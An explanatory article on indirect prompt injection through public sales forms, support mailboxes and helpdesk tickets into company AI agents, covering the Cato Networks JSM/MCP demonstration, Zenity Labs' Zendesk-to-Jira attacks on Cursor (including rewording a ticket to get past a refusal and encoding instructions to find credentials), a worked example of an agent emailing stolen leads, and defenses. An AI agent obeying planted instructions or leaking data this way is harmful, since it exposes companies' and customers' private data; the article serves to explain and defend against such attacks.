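# Prompt injection through public forms and helpdesk tickets into company AI agents

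## How strangers' forms and tickets reach a company's AI agents

An outsider can carry out a prompt injection attack by writing to a company through a sales enquiry form, support portal or support mailbox, as any customer might, and including instructions for an AI model in the message. When an AI system inside the company later reads the message while doing a job for an employee, it may follow those instructions as though the employee had given them. Because the system often has the employee's own access, the attacker can obtain or alter company data without logging in to anything internal. The best-known demonstrations, from 2025, involved products from the business-software companies Salesforce and Atlassian.

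An *intake channel* is any route by which people outside a company put text into its systems. Companies build these channels for strangers to use, so an attacker can start without breaking in.

### From message to record

Most submissions end up in one of two kinds of system. A customer relationship management (CRM) system, such as Salesforce's, is a database of a company's customers, sales leads and support cases. A lead is a possible buyer who is interested in the company (Salesforce, 2023), and a case is one customer's request for help. Helpdesk systems, such as Atlassian's Jira Service Management (JSM), also hold requests for help, usually called tickets. They sort these into queues, which are lists from which support staff take their next task.

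Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature captures leads from websites. An administrator picks the form's fields, Salesforce generates the HTML, and the company's webmaster pastes it into a page. Each submission then automatically becomes a lead record. Assignment rules send the lead to a salesperson or a queue based on criteria such as the sender's country or the product of interest, and leads that match no rule go to a default owner. The company can name one of its own users as the creator of all these records, and Salesforce requires that user to have permission to modify all data and send email. The stranger who fills in the form doesn't gain those permissions, but their text enters the database under the name of a user who has them. Salesforce offers reCAPTCHA, which keeps out spam bots but doesn't stop a person from filling in the form by hand. It is on by default only in Salesforce accounts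 created after the Winter '19 release.

Support cases arrive in much the same way. With Web-to-Case, a form on the company's website creates cases, up to a limit of 5,000 a day. With Email-to-Case, the company forwards its support mailbox to Salesforce, which turns each incoming email into a case. Salesforce's *Create Basic Service Channels*, a training unit for administrators, recommends advertising the address on websites, brochures and business cards, which helps attackers as well as customers. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines*, a write-up by security researchers, treats both features as ways into the CRM without authentication, because the email address is easy to find and companies often put the forms on public pages.

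JSM takes requests by email, a web portal, the chat program Slack, and a form that a company can embed in its own website, according to Atlassian's *What are request channels?* Atlassian's *About requests and work items* explains that the "request" the customer sees and the "work item" the staff see are two views of one thing, and that the customer's later comments are added to the work item. An outsider can therefore add text to a record after the staff have begun to work on it.

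A portal's administrator decides how open it is. Atlassian's *How to Manage Access to Jira Service Management Projects and Requests* distinguishes "Restricted" projects, where only invited customers can submit requests, from "Open" ones, where anyone can. It suggests open projects for companies that support individual users of, for example, a free finance app. In the most permissive setup, described in Atlassian's *How customer account settings impact space permissions*, a person can file a request without logging in. The portal asks for an email address and creates an account, and the person needs a password only to view the request later.

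Restricting access reduces the number of people who can submit requests, but an attacker may be able to use someone else's access. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), a report from the security company Cato Networks, describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a request through the partner's legitimate access. The researchers also found that an ordinary search-engine query turns up many companies' Jira Service Management (JSM) portals.

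A company may also connect its helpdesk to the tracker its programmers use, so that a helpdesk ticket automatically creates a copy in the tracker. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a common pairing in which Zendesk, a helpdesk product, feeds Jira, Atlassian's work tracker for software teams. A stranger's email to a support address then appears among tickets that the developers wrote themselves.

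### What an agent does with the record

An *agent* is a language model that can call tools, such as searching records or sending email, to carry out a task. (Helpdesk manuals, including Atlassian's, also use the word for human support staff.) The agent picks a tool, usually reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. Salesforce's standard tools include ones for finding records that match certain conditions, summarising a record and drafting an email. Atlassian offers AI that prioritises incoming requests, assigns them to staff and summarises long tickets. Other tools can change data, and Zenity Labs points out that an administrator needs two clicks to let Salesforce's assistant update a customer's contact details.

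Agents can also reach these systems from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server makes one service's functions available to any compatible application. Atlassian's MCP server lets another company's AI assistant search, create and edit Jira work items and Confluence wiki pages, and search source code.

When a model summarises a ticket, the stranger's words and the employee's request are both in its context, the text from which it produces its next output. *Indirect prompt injection* exploits this by planting instructions in content that a model will later read while doing someone else's task. The word "indirect" distinguishes it from a user typing a manipulative prompt straight into a chatbot.

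Products differ in how much of a record they pass to the model. When Zenity Labs examined Salesforce's Einstein assistant, the assistant's record search returned only one free-text field, the subject line, which Salesforce limits to 255 characters. A tool that summarises a whole case would take in more text.

What planted instructions can do depends heavily on the account the agent runs under. Often this is the account of the employee using it. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* describes such agents as logged in as the person they are helping, with the same permissions. *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, from ServiceNow, another large supplier of helpdesk software, describes agents that run by default under the identity of the person who invokes them. Atlassian's MCP server likewise grants no access beyond what the user already has. Vendors present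 this as a safeguard, and it does prevent employees from using the agent to view files that are closed to them. It gives no protection against a stranger whose text has reached the agent, because that text could direct the agent to anything the employee is allowed to see.

The alternative is to give the agent its own account, with permissions that an administrator can keep narrow or make broad. Atlassian's *How to configure the Use agent action* describes both options for agents in automations. It also describes a separate switch, off by default, that lets the agent create, edit and delete content.

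### What sets the agent to work

In the simplest arrangement, **an employee asks** the agent about the record. A salesperson might ask for a summary of the day's leads, or a support engineer might ask for help with a ticket. The planted text does nothing until someone asks, and the attacker cannot choose when that happens, but staff make such requests every day. In the JSM demonstration by Waizel and colleagues, the request came from a support engineer using an AI model connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The employee is present and may notice something odd, though perhaps only after the agent has acted.

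In other setups, **an automation runs when a submission arrives**, without anyone prompting the agent. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes how this works in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents. When an event occurs, such as a new row appearing in a database, the trigger sends the agent a message called the "payload". The payload holds information about the event and usually some instructions, which the agent uses to choose its actions. By default, the payload for a new or changed row contains the row's content and an instruction to use it. If the row came from a web form, the stranger's words and the agent author's instruction reach the agent in a single message.

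These triggers run with the credentials of whoever built the agent, and Microsoft warns that other people may be able to access data through them. Microsoft announced that triggers using the end user's credentials instead would enter public preview on 30 July 2026, according to a notice republished by itelio.

Microsoft also sells a ready-made version for helpdesks, the Case Management Agent, which starts work when an email arrives on an existing case. A company can choose how much to automate in each line of business. At full automation, the agent writes to the customer and can update the case, using an account with the customer service representative role. At a lower setting, it only drafts emails, which staff review and send. Atlassian's *Automate Rovo agents* describes agents that start when a work item appears and can act without asking for confirmation each time. ServiceNow's *Use email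 agentic workflow* covers agents that work out what the sender of an inbound email wants, carry out actions and draft the answer. These manuals are good evidence of what the products can do, but not of how many companies have turned the automation on.

The third possibility is that **the record is copied to another team**, whose agent reads it. In the example from Zenity Labs, a developer uses Cursor, an AI code editor, with an MCP connection to Jira, and asks it to deal with a ticket that began as an email to customer support. Copying changes what the attacker can gain, because a support engineer's agent can look up customers and their cases, while a developer's agent can read source code and any passwords or access keys stored with it. The people who opened the support mailbox to the public may not know that its contents reach a code editor.

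Atlassian's *Connect any coding agent to your system of record* describes Jira rules that start Cursor, GitHub Copilot or Claude automatically, for instance when a work item is created. If a company wrote such a rule broadly enough to cover tickets copied from its helpdesk, a stranger's email could start a coding agent with no employee involved.

### One enquiry, followed through

In an invented example, a maker of industrial pumps has an enquiry form on its website. A stranger fills it in with a plausible name and an email address that he controls. In the message box he asks about delivery times, then tells any AI assistant handling the enquiry to look up the company's other current leads and include their details in its answer. Web-to-Lead turns the submission, including these instructions, into a lead, and an assignment rule puts it in the queue for his region.

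The next morning, a saleswoman asks her agent to go through the new leads and answer the simple ones. Her request is the **trigger**. The agent fetches the record, and the model reads the passage together with the question about delivery. The model may ignore the passage, but if it treats the passage as part of the job, the agent searches the CRM. Because the agent runs under the saleswoman's account, the search returns the name, telephone number and likely order of every prospect she can see. This is the attack's **reach into private data**. The agent then emails the address on the form, answering the question about delivery and adding the list. The email is the **way out**, and sending stolen data to the attacker this way is called *exfiltration*. ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce agents, also began with a Web-to-Lead form.

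Changing any one of the four parts changes the outcome. If the pump company's agent could only draft emails, the saleswoman would probably spot a list of other customers in the draft and delete it. Data can also leave by routes that are harder to notice. In the JSM demonstration, the agent wrote the data back into the ticket, where the outsider who had filed it could read it. Zenity Labs had Cursor prepare a request to an attacker-controlled website, with the secret in the web address. They also noted that a comment on a copied Jira ticket can reach the customer if the two systems synchronise in both directions.

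An attacker may want to do damage instead of stealing data. The attack then needs a **harmful action** in place of a way out, because nothing has to be sent back. The passage in the pump enquiry could have told the agent to overwrite customers' contact details, as Zenity Labs got Salesforce's assistant to do in a test. The agent would need permission to change records, and a ban on outgoing email would not help. In *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) applied the name "lethal trifecta" to the Zendesk-to-Jira attack. The trifecta covers private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, but not this kind of damage or what triggers the agent.

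## Why an agent may obey text that a stranger submitted

When the saleswoman at the pump company asks her agent to go through the new leads, the model receives the operator's standing instructions, her question, and the stranger's enquiry. The software joins them into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and the model predicts what should come next. A model that is good at following written instructions may also follow those in the enquiry, because nothing forces it to treat the enquiry only as information.

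Developers mark where the operator's text, the user's message and a tool's output begin and end, and they train models to give an instruction from a tool less weight than one from a user. But a model can also infer where a passage came from by its style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the label or the style has more influence. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise which label a passage carried. During training they put identical web text under each label in turn, so that the probes could not rely on the wording. They then labelled real users' messages as tool output, which is how a submitted record usually reaches an agent. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the text came from the user, and the probability of tool output never exceeded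 20%.

Agents obeyed planted commands more often when this internal confusion was stronger. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the planted command succeeded 2% of the time when it registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. Ye and colleagues probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to later work.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no amount of training can remove the problem completely. A model converts a word such as "send" into the same numbers whether it appears in an instruction or a customer's letter. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for telling them apart by these numbers alone is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical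 patterns of numbers and 1 when the patterns never overlap, so the error rate reaches zero only when there is no overlap. For the deeper layers of a model, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap but do not prove it. They add that training covers a finite number of phrasings, while an attacker can choose from an unlimited number.

The theorem concerns only whether a model's decisions about tools depend on the meaning of untrusted text and not on its encoding. A model that obeyed every stranger's request, however it was phrased, would meet that condition. Attacks can also fail without a guarantee. In Pant and colleagues' experiment, two small models refused all five attacks. The theorem doesn't apply to systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

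### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translated users' code, had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler's permission covered that file, so the operating system let it write there, and the billing records were lost.

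Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its own licence, and it could not specify which one it was using for a particular file. The pump company's agent is in a similar position. Its authority comes from the saleswoman, but the instruction to look up the other leads comes from a stranger who has none.

Hardy proposed giving the compiler a *capability*, an object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would have to supply the capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have one for it. This works because the compiler receives the file name as a separate item that clearly comes from the user. But an agent's next action depends on everything in its context, so nobody can tell from a search request whose words caused it. *Silent Egress* (2026)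 describes the resulting uncertainty as uncertainty about what the employee intended. When the saleswoman said to "answer the simple ones", she did not specify what an answer may contain.

Some writers define "confused deputy" differently, and the difference affects which safeguards help. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term only for cases where a logged-in user gets an agent to open something that the agent may access but the user may not, such as a table of colleagues' salaries. Running the agent under that user's own account prevents this. It does not prevent the attack on the pump company, because the person without permission there is a stranger who never logs in.

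### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal private data through a confused deputy only if the agent can access the data and send it outside. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists these two conditions and a third, that the agent reads content an attacker can control. The pump company's agent meets all three because it can access the CRM, reads the form's message box and can send email.

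Email is only one way an agent could leak stolen data. Willison also counts any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, because the requested address can contain the data. A link can leak data in the same way when the employee clicks it. If the pump company let its agent only draft replies, the company would still have to check whether the drafts could display external images.

Snyk Labs (2025), the research arm of a security company, calls the same combination a "toxic flow" and notes that many different sets of tools produce it. In response to the JSM demonstration, Willison (2025) pointed out that a single product, Atlassian's MCP server, met all three conditions. Each function is useful and looks harmless alone. At the pump company, marketing might open the form, an administrator might connect the agent to the CRM, and a sales manager might later allow it to send routine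 replies, without any of them deciding to take a large risk.

The theft requires all three conditions and a model that complies with the injected instructions. Removing any one condition stops the theft even if the model complies completely. Willison therefore advises removing one, usually the agent's means of sending data out, rather than trusting the model to refuse.

### Script left in a form

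This attack resembles stored cross-site scripting, a familiar problem for web developers. An attacker types code into a form, and the website saves it. When a member of staff later opens the record, her browser runs the code, which can then do much of what she can do while logged in. In both attacks, an outsider submits text that is stored in a database and later takes effect with an insider's authority.

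Websites can reliably prevent cross-site scripting by escaping submitted text before displaying it. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as the angle brackets around a tag, with codes that the browser shows as ordinary characters. Developers sometimes forget to do this, or use the wrong kind of escaping for the place where the text appears. When they do it correctly, an attacker cannot get around it by rewording the text, because browsers follow a fixed grammar in which escaped text cannot be code.

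In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the form's contents so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent separation, because internally there is only ever the "next token". Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or mark the outside text as data, but they are then adding a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

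He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting the damage it can do. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. He says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. That caution seems right, since his argument rests on how current models work, and researchers are trying designs that separate instructions from data.

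OpenAI accepts much of this but draws a more hopeful comparison. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and will face some customers who try to deceive them. Companies have never had an equivalent of escaping for their staff, so they limit how large a refund one person can give and flag suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends similar controls for agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, called OpenAI's earlier comparison with scams and social engineering misleading. One weakness of the comparison is scale, because a caller who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, whereas text that works on a model may work at every company that uses that model in the same way.

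### Why a company cannot ignore every request

Planted instructions can also reach an agent through a web page or shared document, but the attacker then has to get the agent to read it. With a public form or helpdesk, the company has asked for the text and committed itself to reading it. A browsing agent can keep to familiar sites, but a sales team that read only enquiries from people it knew would lose the new customers it built the form to reach. The CRM also stores the enquiry, so one submission may reach an agent that summarises leads on Monday and another that writes replies on Tuesday. However, the company controls the design of its form, so it can restrict what people submit in a way it can't on the open web, by replacing a message box with a menu or a short field.

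Tickets are awkward to screen for injected instructions because they exist to ask for something. "Please resend my invoice" is an instruction from an outsider, and the support team's job is to carry it out. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that existing detectors typically treat any instruction in outside content as an attack, so they flag harmless ones too. The researchers instead separate instructions that conflict with the user's task from those that fit it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise describes a good policy as one that finds the instructions inside the data and then decides whether the agent should follow them.

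An agent that followed no outside instructions could still make mistakes, because false data can end up in its tool calls. If a stranger submits the form under an existing customer's name but gives his own email address, an agent that ignores the message box might still send him that customer's quotation.

Whether a request is legitimate often depends on facts that the message doesn't contain. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If the agent sees exactly the same information whether the approval is real or invented, it must pay with the same probability, q, in both cases. It then pays the fraudulent claim with probability q and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − q. These two error rates add up to 1 whatever the agent's policy,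 so making the agent more cautious lowers one only by raising the other.

The company can escape this trade-off by giving the agent something to check, such as a record of approvals, or by having it ask the department head. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment, though they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision. The argument also applies less to bulk theft than to small frauds. No honest buyer of pumps needs a list of the company's other prospects, so an agent can refuse that request without losing business. A request to change a delivery address is much harder to judge, because honest customers often make it.

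One message can also contain both a proper request and an improper one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads in which a colleague asked, in the same message, for an internal task the agent was allowed to do and for an unapproved email to an outsider. When the agents had no explicit rule about outside email, they sent it in 6% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by adding an improper request to a believable question about delivery times.

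### Why filtering cannot be complete

A company could screen submissions before an agent reads them. A list of forbidden phrases is the weakest method because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. Trained classifiers can recognise phrasings that nobody listed, but they still depend on signs of an attack in the text.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had not given. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard for them because developers train such classifiers on typical attack wording, and because their input was only the email, without any record of what the user had authorised. A filter on a public form also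 lacks that information, since it examines the enquiry before any employee has asked the agent for anything. OpenAI similarly compares spotting such messages to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt. The proof hides the harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell that a request is there. The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption and on specially built models whose behaviour Ball and colleagues call contrived. It rules out a general guarantee for fast filters, but gives no reason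 to think that an ordinary sales agent would decode such a puzzle.

Filters can still improve. Jia and colleagues' detector, which examines how the model relates the outside text to the user's request, outperformed detectors that look for any instruction at all. An incomplete filter makes each submission less likely to succeed, but whether that is enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Willison (2025) considers even 99% "a failing grade" in application security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

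### What repetition does to a small risk

Suppose that each submission succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single submission fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that a single submission succeeds, is 0.5%, one submission will almost certainly fail. With 200 submissions, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 139th submission and 95% at the 598th. Two hundred submissions is only 4% of the daily limit for Web-to-Case. If a better model or filter reduced p tenfold, to 0.05%, the attacker would need about 2,000 submissions for the same 63% chance. That helps the company, particularly if someone notices 2,000 strange enquiries, but an attacker who can automate submissions may still be able to send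 that many.

The formula can overstate the risk because real submissions are unlikely to be independent. If an attacker uses a single text, and one company in ten runs an agent that obeys it 5% of the time while the other nine run agents that never obey it, the average success rate is still 0.5%. But the chance that at least one of 200 submissions to a randomly chosen company succeeds is only about 10%, because repetition achieves nothing at the nine resistant companies. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in attempts to get past models' safety training. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many prompts, it shrinks much more slowly because some prompts hardly ever work. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N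 Sampling* (2026) therefore uses different formulas for fresh attempts on random targets and repeated attempts on one target.

Test results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, fit this pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% for ten, close to the measured rate, and 99% for a hundred, far above it. A company can lower the risk further by reacting to attacks. If a support engineer notices the third strange ticket and blocks the sender, attempts 4 to 200 never reach the agent.

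The formula can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from failed attempts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian began with emails that made an assistant act without authorisation in 0.67% of scenarios. At that rate, 45 independent attempts would succeed about 26% of the time. When another model wrote the emails and revised them after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The attacking model had big advantages, since it could read the assistant's instructions and received feedback from a judge. Much of the gain also came from better writing at the outset, as its first email already worked in 61.4% of scenarios. Someone filling in a web form usually sees only the reply, if there is one, but the reply can show whether an agent wrote it and which parts of the message the agent used. A company that logs failed tool calls may notice the repeated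 attempts.

### From possibility to frequency

Nobody can work out p from theory, because the argument that everything reaches the model as one stream of text applies to every current agent built in the usual way, yet their records differ widely. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a later Anthropic model resisted the attacks in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, though in Gray Swan's broader test attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

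A long run of failed attacks puts an upper limit on p but doesn't show that p is zero. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed, and thought that AI companies' training had made such attacks much harder. He still advised against using an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. If those 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally skilled, they would show with 95% confidence that p was below about 0.05%. At exactly that rate, at least one of 200 submissions would succeed about 10% of the time. The limit would also apply only to that agent and to attackers of that skill. A sales agent that reads web leads has a different model, different tools and a different amount of strangers' text to read, so its rate has to be estimated from tests of similar agents.

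## Demonstrations through helpdesk tickets and support mailboxes

Security companies test this kind of attack by setting up a helpdesk, planting instructions in a ticket or an email, and recording what the agent does. A successful demonstration shows that the attack worked at least once against one arrangement of products. The chance that a single submission succeeds remains almost unknown, because researchers can rewrite a ticket until it works and seldom report how many versions failed. The companies also sell protection against such attacks and have a reason to make them sound serious, so it matters which steps they carried out and which they assumed.

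### Stolen data written back into the ticket

Atlassian launched its MCP server in May 2025, and on 19 June Waizel and colleagues at Cato Networks published an attack on helpdesks that use it. Posing as an outside customer, they filed a Jira Service Management (JSM) ticket that contained instructions for an AI model. A support engineer then handled the ticket with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which had access to the MCP server. The model followed the instructions, collected internal JSM data that the customer should not have seen, and wrote it into the ticket.

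The engineer triggered the attack by working on the ticket as usual. The agent could reach any private data that the engineer's own account could open, and it leaked the data by writing it into the ticket, which the customer could read. The attacker never connected to the MCP server, so restricting who may use the server would not have stopped the attack. Blocking outgoing email or visits to unknown websites would not have helped either, because the agent only had to edit a record that support staff edit every day. The attack does require the agent to write somewhere the customer can see. An agent that could only read tickets, or write only notes for staff, might still have collected the data but could not have passed it to the customer. Cato advises blocking or flagging any MCP call that creates, adds or edits something, a rule that customers can set in one of its products.

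In their written account, Waizel and colleagues do not say which version of Claude Sonnet they used, how many tickets they tried, or whether the engineer had to approve the model's actions. The last detail matters most, because an engineer who had asked only for a summary could have refused a request to add other customers' data to the ticket. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, a news report from the same day, describes the outsider as anonymous, which fits an open portal but not a restricted one.

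Another security firm, General Analysis, soon obtained the same result with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for software developers. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the firm's scenario, in which a developer asked the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connected to the database through an account that bypasses row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each user can see. One of the customer messages contained an attacker's instructions. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the agent then fetched private data and wrote it into a text field that the attacker could read. General Analysis had built the database for the test, so no real company lost anything. But two firms got data out of unrelated products in the same way, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to Atlassian's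 server.

### "Living off AI" and Atlassian's answer

Waizel and colleagues call their attack "living off AI". The name echoes "living off the land", a security term for intruders who use legitimate tools already on a victim's computers instead of bringing their own. In the JSM case, the attacker supplies only text and relies on the company's model, tools and permissions. Waizel and colleagues apply the phrase to any system in which AI acts on untrusted input without isolating it. This definition largely overlaps with indirect prompt injection, but puts more emphasis on whose access the attacker uses.

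They also describe a longer, hypothetical attack. An attacker who has taken over the partner's email account uses the partner's access to file a request for a product improvement, with instructions hidden in it. When a product manager uses AI to answer the request, the agent also adds a comment to every open Jira issue, announcing maintenance and linking to a fake Confluence page. The next day a tester clicks the link, sees nothing of interest and closes the page, but it has already installed malware that steals the tester's passwords and lets the attacker move through the company's network.

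Here the agent does harm by spreading a link, and it sends no data to anybody. The first half of the attack resembles the demonstration, because in both a model writes text into Jira with an employee's authority. The comments would presumably appear under the product manager's name, which would make colleagues more willing to click. But commenting on every open issue takes many more actions than editing one ticket, and at any point the model could stop or somebody could notice. The second half relies on conventional hacking. Opening a web page does not normally install malware on an up-to-date computer, so the attacker would also need an unpatched flaw or a further mistake by the tester.

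Atlassian's note to customers about the risks of MCP does not mention Cato. In it, Atlassian calls the use of AI applications with its products "a customer-elected action", which leaves the decision, and by implication much of the responsibility, with the customer. Atlassian also acknowledges that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and may treat a command in a document or web page as one from the user. Its examples do not include support tickets, although JSM exists to collect text from outsiders.

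In the note, Atlassian recommends giving the AI only the access it needs, having a person approve any action that changes data, checking every source of tools, and logging what the AI does. Human approval would address the JSM attack directly if the engineer read what he was approving. Restricting access is harder, because a support engineer often has to look up other tickets to solve one. Atlassian announced no change to the MCP server in the note, and Waizel and colleagues report no fix. It's not obvious what a patch would change, because the server gave an authorised employee's software only data the employee was entitled to see.

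Cato also included the demonstration in its 2026 threat report, according to VentureBeat, so the company evidently considers the risk current. But the model in the 2025 test is well over a year old, and a newer one might not follow the instructions injected in the same ticket.

### From a support mailbox to a programmer's computer

The Jira Service Management (JSM) attack stayed within the helpdesk, but support emails can also reach programmers' agents. On 1 August 2025, Zenity Labs published tests of what can happen when a company copies these emails from Zendesk into Jira, where the agents read them. A developer triggered the attack by asking Cursor, a coding agent, for help with a ticket. Cursor could read the project's source code, comment in Jira through an MCP connection, and make web requests.

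In the first test, the ticket contained a direct request for API keys, the secret codes a program uses to identify itself to another. Cursor refused, stating in its displayed reasoning that it should not search for or expose sensitive data. Zenity researcher Marina Simakov then rewrote the ticket. The new version used a harmless everyday word for the secrets and defined it by what such codes look like, according to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025). Cursor found an access token in the source code and sent it out.

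The model had some protection, which seems to have depended on recognising what the ticket was asking for. A request for strings of a certain appearance led to the same file as a request for "API keys", but it looked less like an attempt to steal secrets. According to Zenity, Simakov's first rewording got past the protection.

The second test targeted files outside the project. Developers often keep passwords for cloud services elsewhere on their computers, and some let Cursor read those folders to help with troubleshooting. Simakov put dummy credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where real ones would normally be. Cursor's External-File Protection setting was on, but it didn't stop the agent from reading files outside the project. Cursor refused several tickets on security grounds. The one that worked was written as a fault report, with encoded instructions that didn't mention credentials.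 Cursor decoded the instructions, searched the folders, found the dummy credentials and prepared a web request with the credentials in the address.

The agent stopped at the last step to wait for approval and never sent that request. Cursor normally asks the developer to approve each action, but in "auto-run" mode it acts without asking. Zenity's account of the second test is inconsistent, first describing auto-run as enabled and then explaining that Simakov had turned it off as a precaution. Zenity concludes that with auto-run on, the credentials would have gone out automatically. This seems a safe inference, because Cursor did send out a secret in the first test, when auto-run was on.

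It is less clear how much protection the approval step gives in practice. Zenity says auto-run is common because approving every action is exhausting, but it gives no figures. A developer who has left auto-run off sees the web address before anything happens. However, if he has already approved many harmless actions, he may approve this one without reading it, especially when the attacker has written in the ticket that the page contains debugging information.

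Zenity may not have tested the whole route from email to Jira. Its written account starts with tickets already in Jira, and SC Media describes the link to an outside support system as an assumption. But *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter that accompanied Zenity's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, lists a video that includes the earlier step, in which an attacker submits support tickets and an automation copies them into Jira. This step is also the least doubtful part of the attack, because ordinary software copies the tickets and the attacker doesn't need to deceive it.

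Zenity calls the attack "zero-click", a term for attacks that don't require the victim to make a mistake such as opening a link. *Pwn the Enterprise* defines the term by whether users can do anything tangible to protect themselves. Under either definition, a developer's routine question about a ticket doesn't count as a click. But the label makes the attack sound more automatic than it was, because the victim has to ask that question and can protect themselves by leaving auto-run off.

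Zenity reported the problem to Cursor's makers on 27 June 2025. They replied three days later that it was "a known issue" and that MCP servers connected to untrusted data were a serious risk. They advised users to review each server before installing it, to use only those that access trusted content, and to list sensitive files in a configuration file called .cursorignore so that Cursor ignores them. They then closed the report. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reported that, according to Zenity, Cursor's makers were among the vendors that had marked the findings "won't fix".

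The advice is reasonable but hard to apply to this case. A developer who reviewed Atlassian's MCP server would find a reputable product connected to his own company's tracker, and might well trust the tickets there. Whether he should depends on an automation that the support team may have set up. Cursor's makers recommended .cursorignore for secrets stored in the project, but the AWS credentials in the second test were outside the project, and Zenity describes the file as a best effort, not a guarantee. At the same conference, Rebecca Lynch of Nvidia presented other attacks on Cursor. SC Media reported that Cursor's makers had responded to hers by adding optional safeguards, which users again had to turn on themselves. *This Week in AI Security* (Snyder, 2026) reports that Zenity demonstrated zero-click attacks on several products, including Cursor, in March 2026.

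### A mailbox that an agent handles alone

The Cursor attack needed a developer to ask about the right ticket, but Zenity had already attacked an agent that ran without a user prompting it. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent monitored a mailbox for client requests, looked up each client's previous dealings with the firm, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the details. Zenity Labs built and attacked a simplified copy, not McKinsey's own agent.

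Zenity gave its agent a file listing each customer's representative, along with tools for fetching Salesforce records and sending email. Any new message in the mailbox started the agent, no matter who sent it. The company was fictional, and Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reported that the Salesforce account was a sandbox, a separate copy for testing. The test therefore put no real customer's data at risk.

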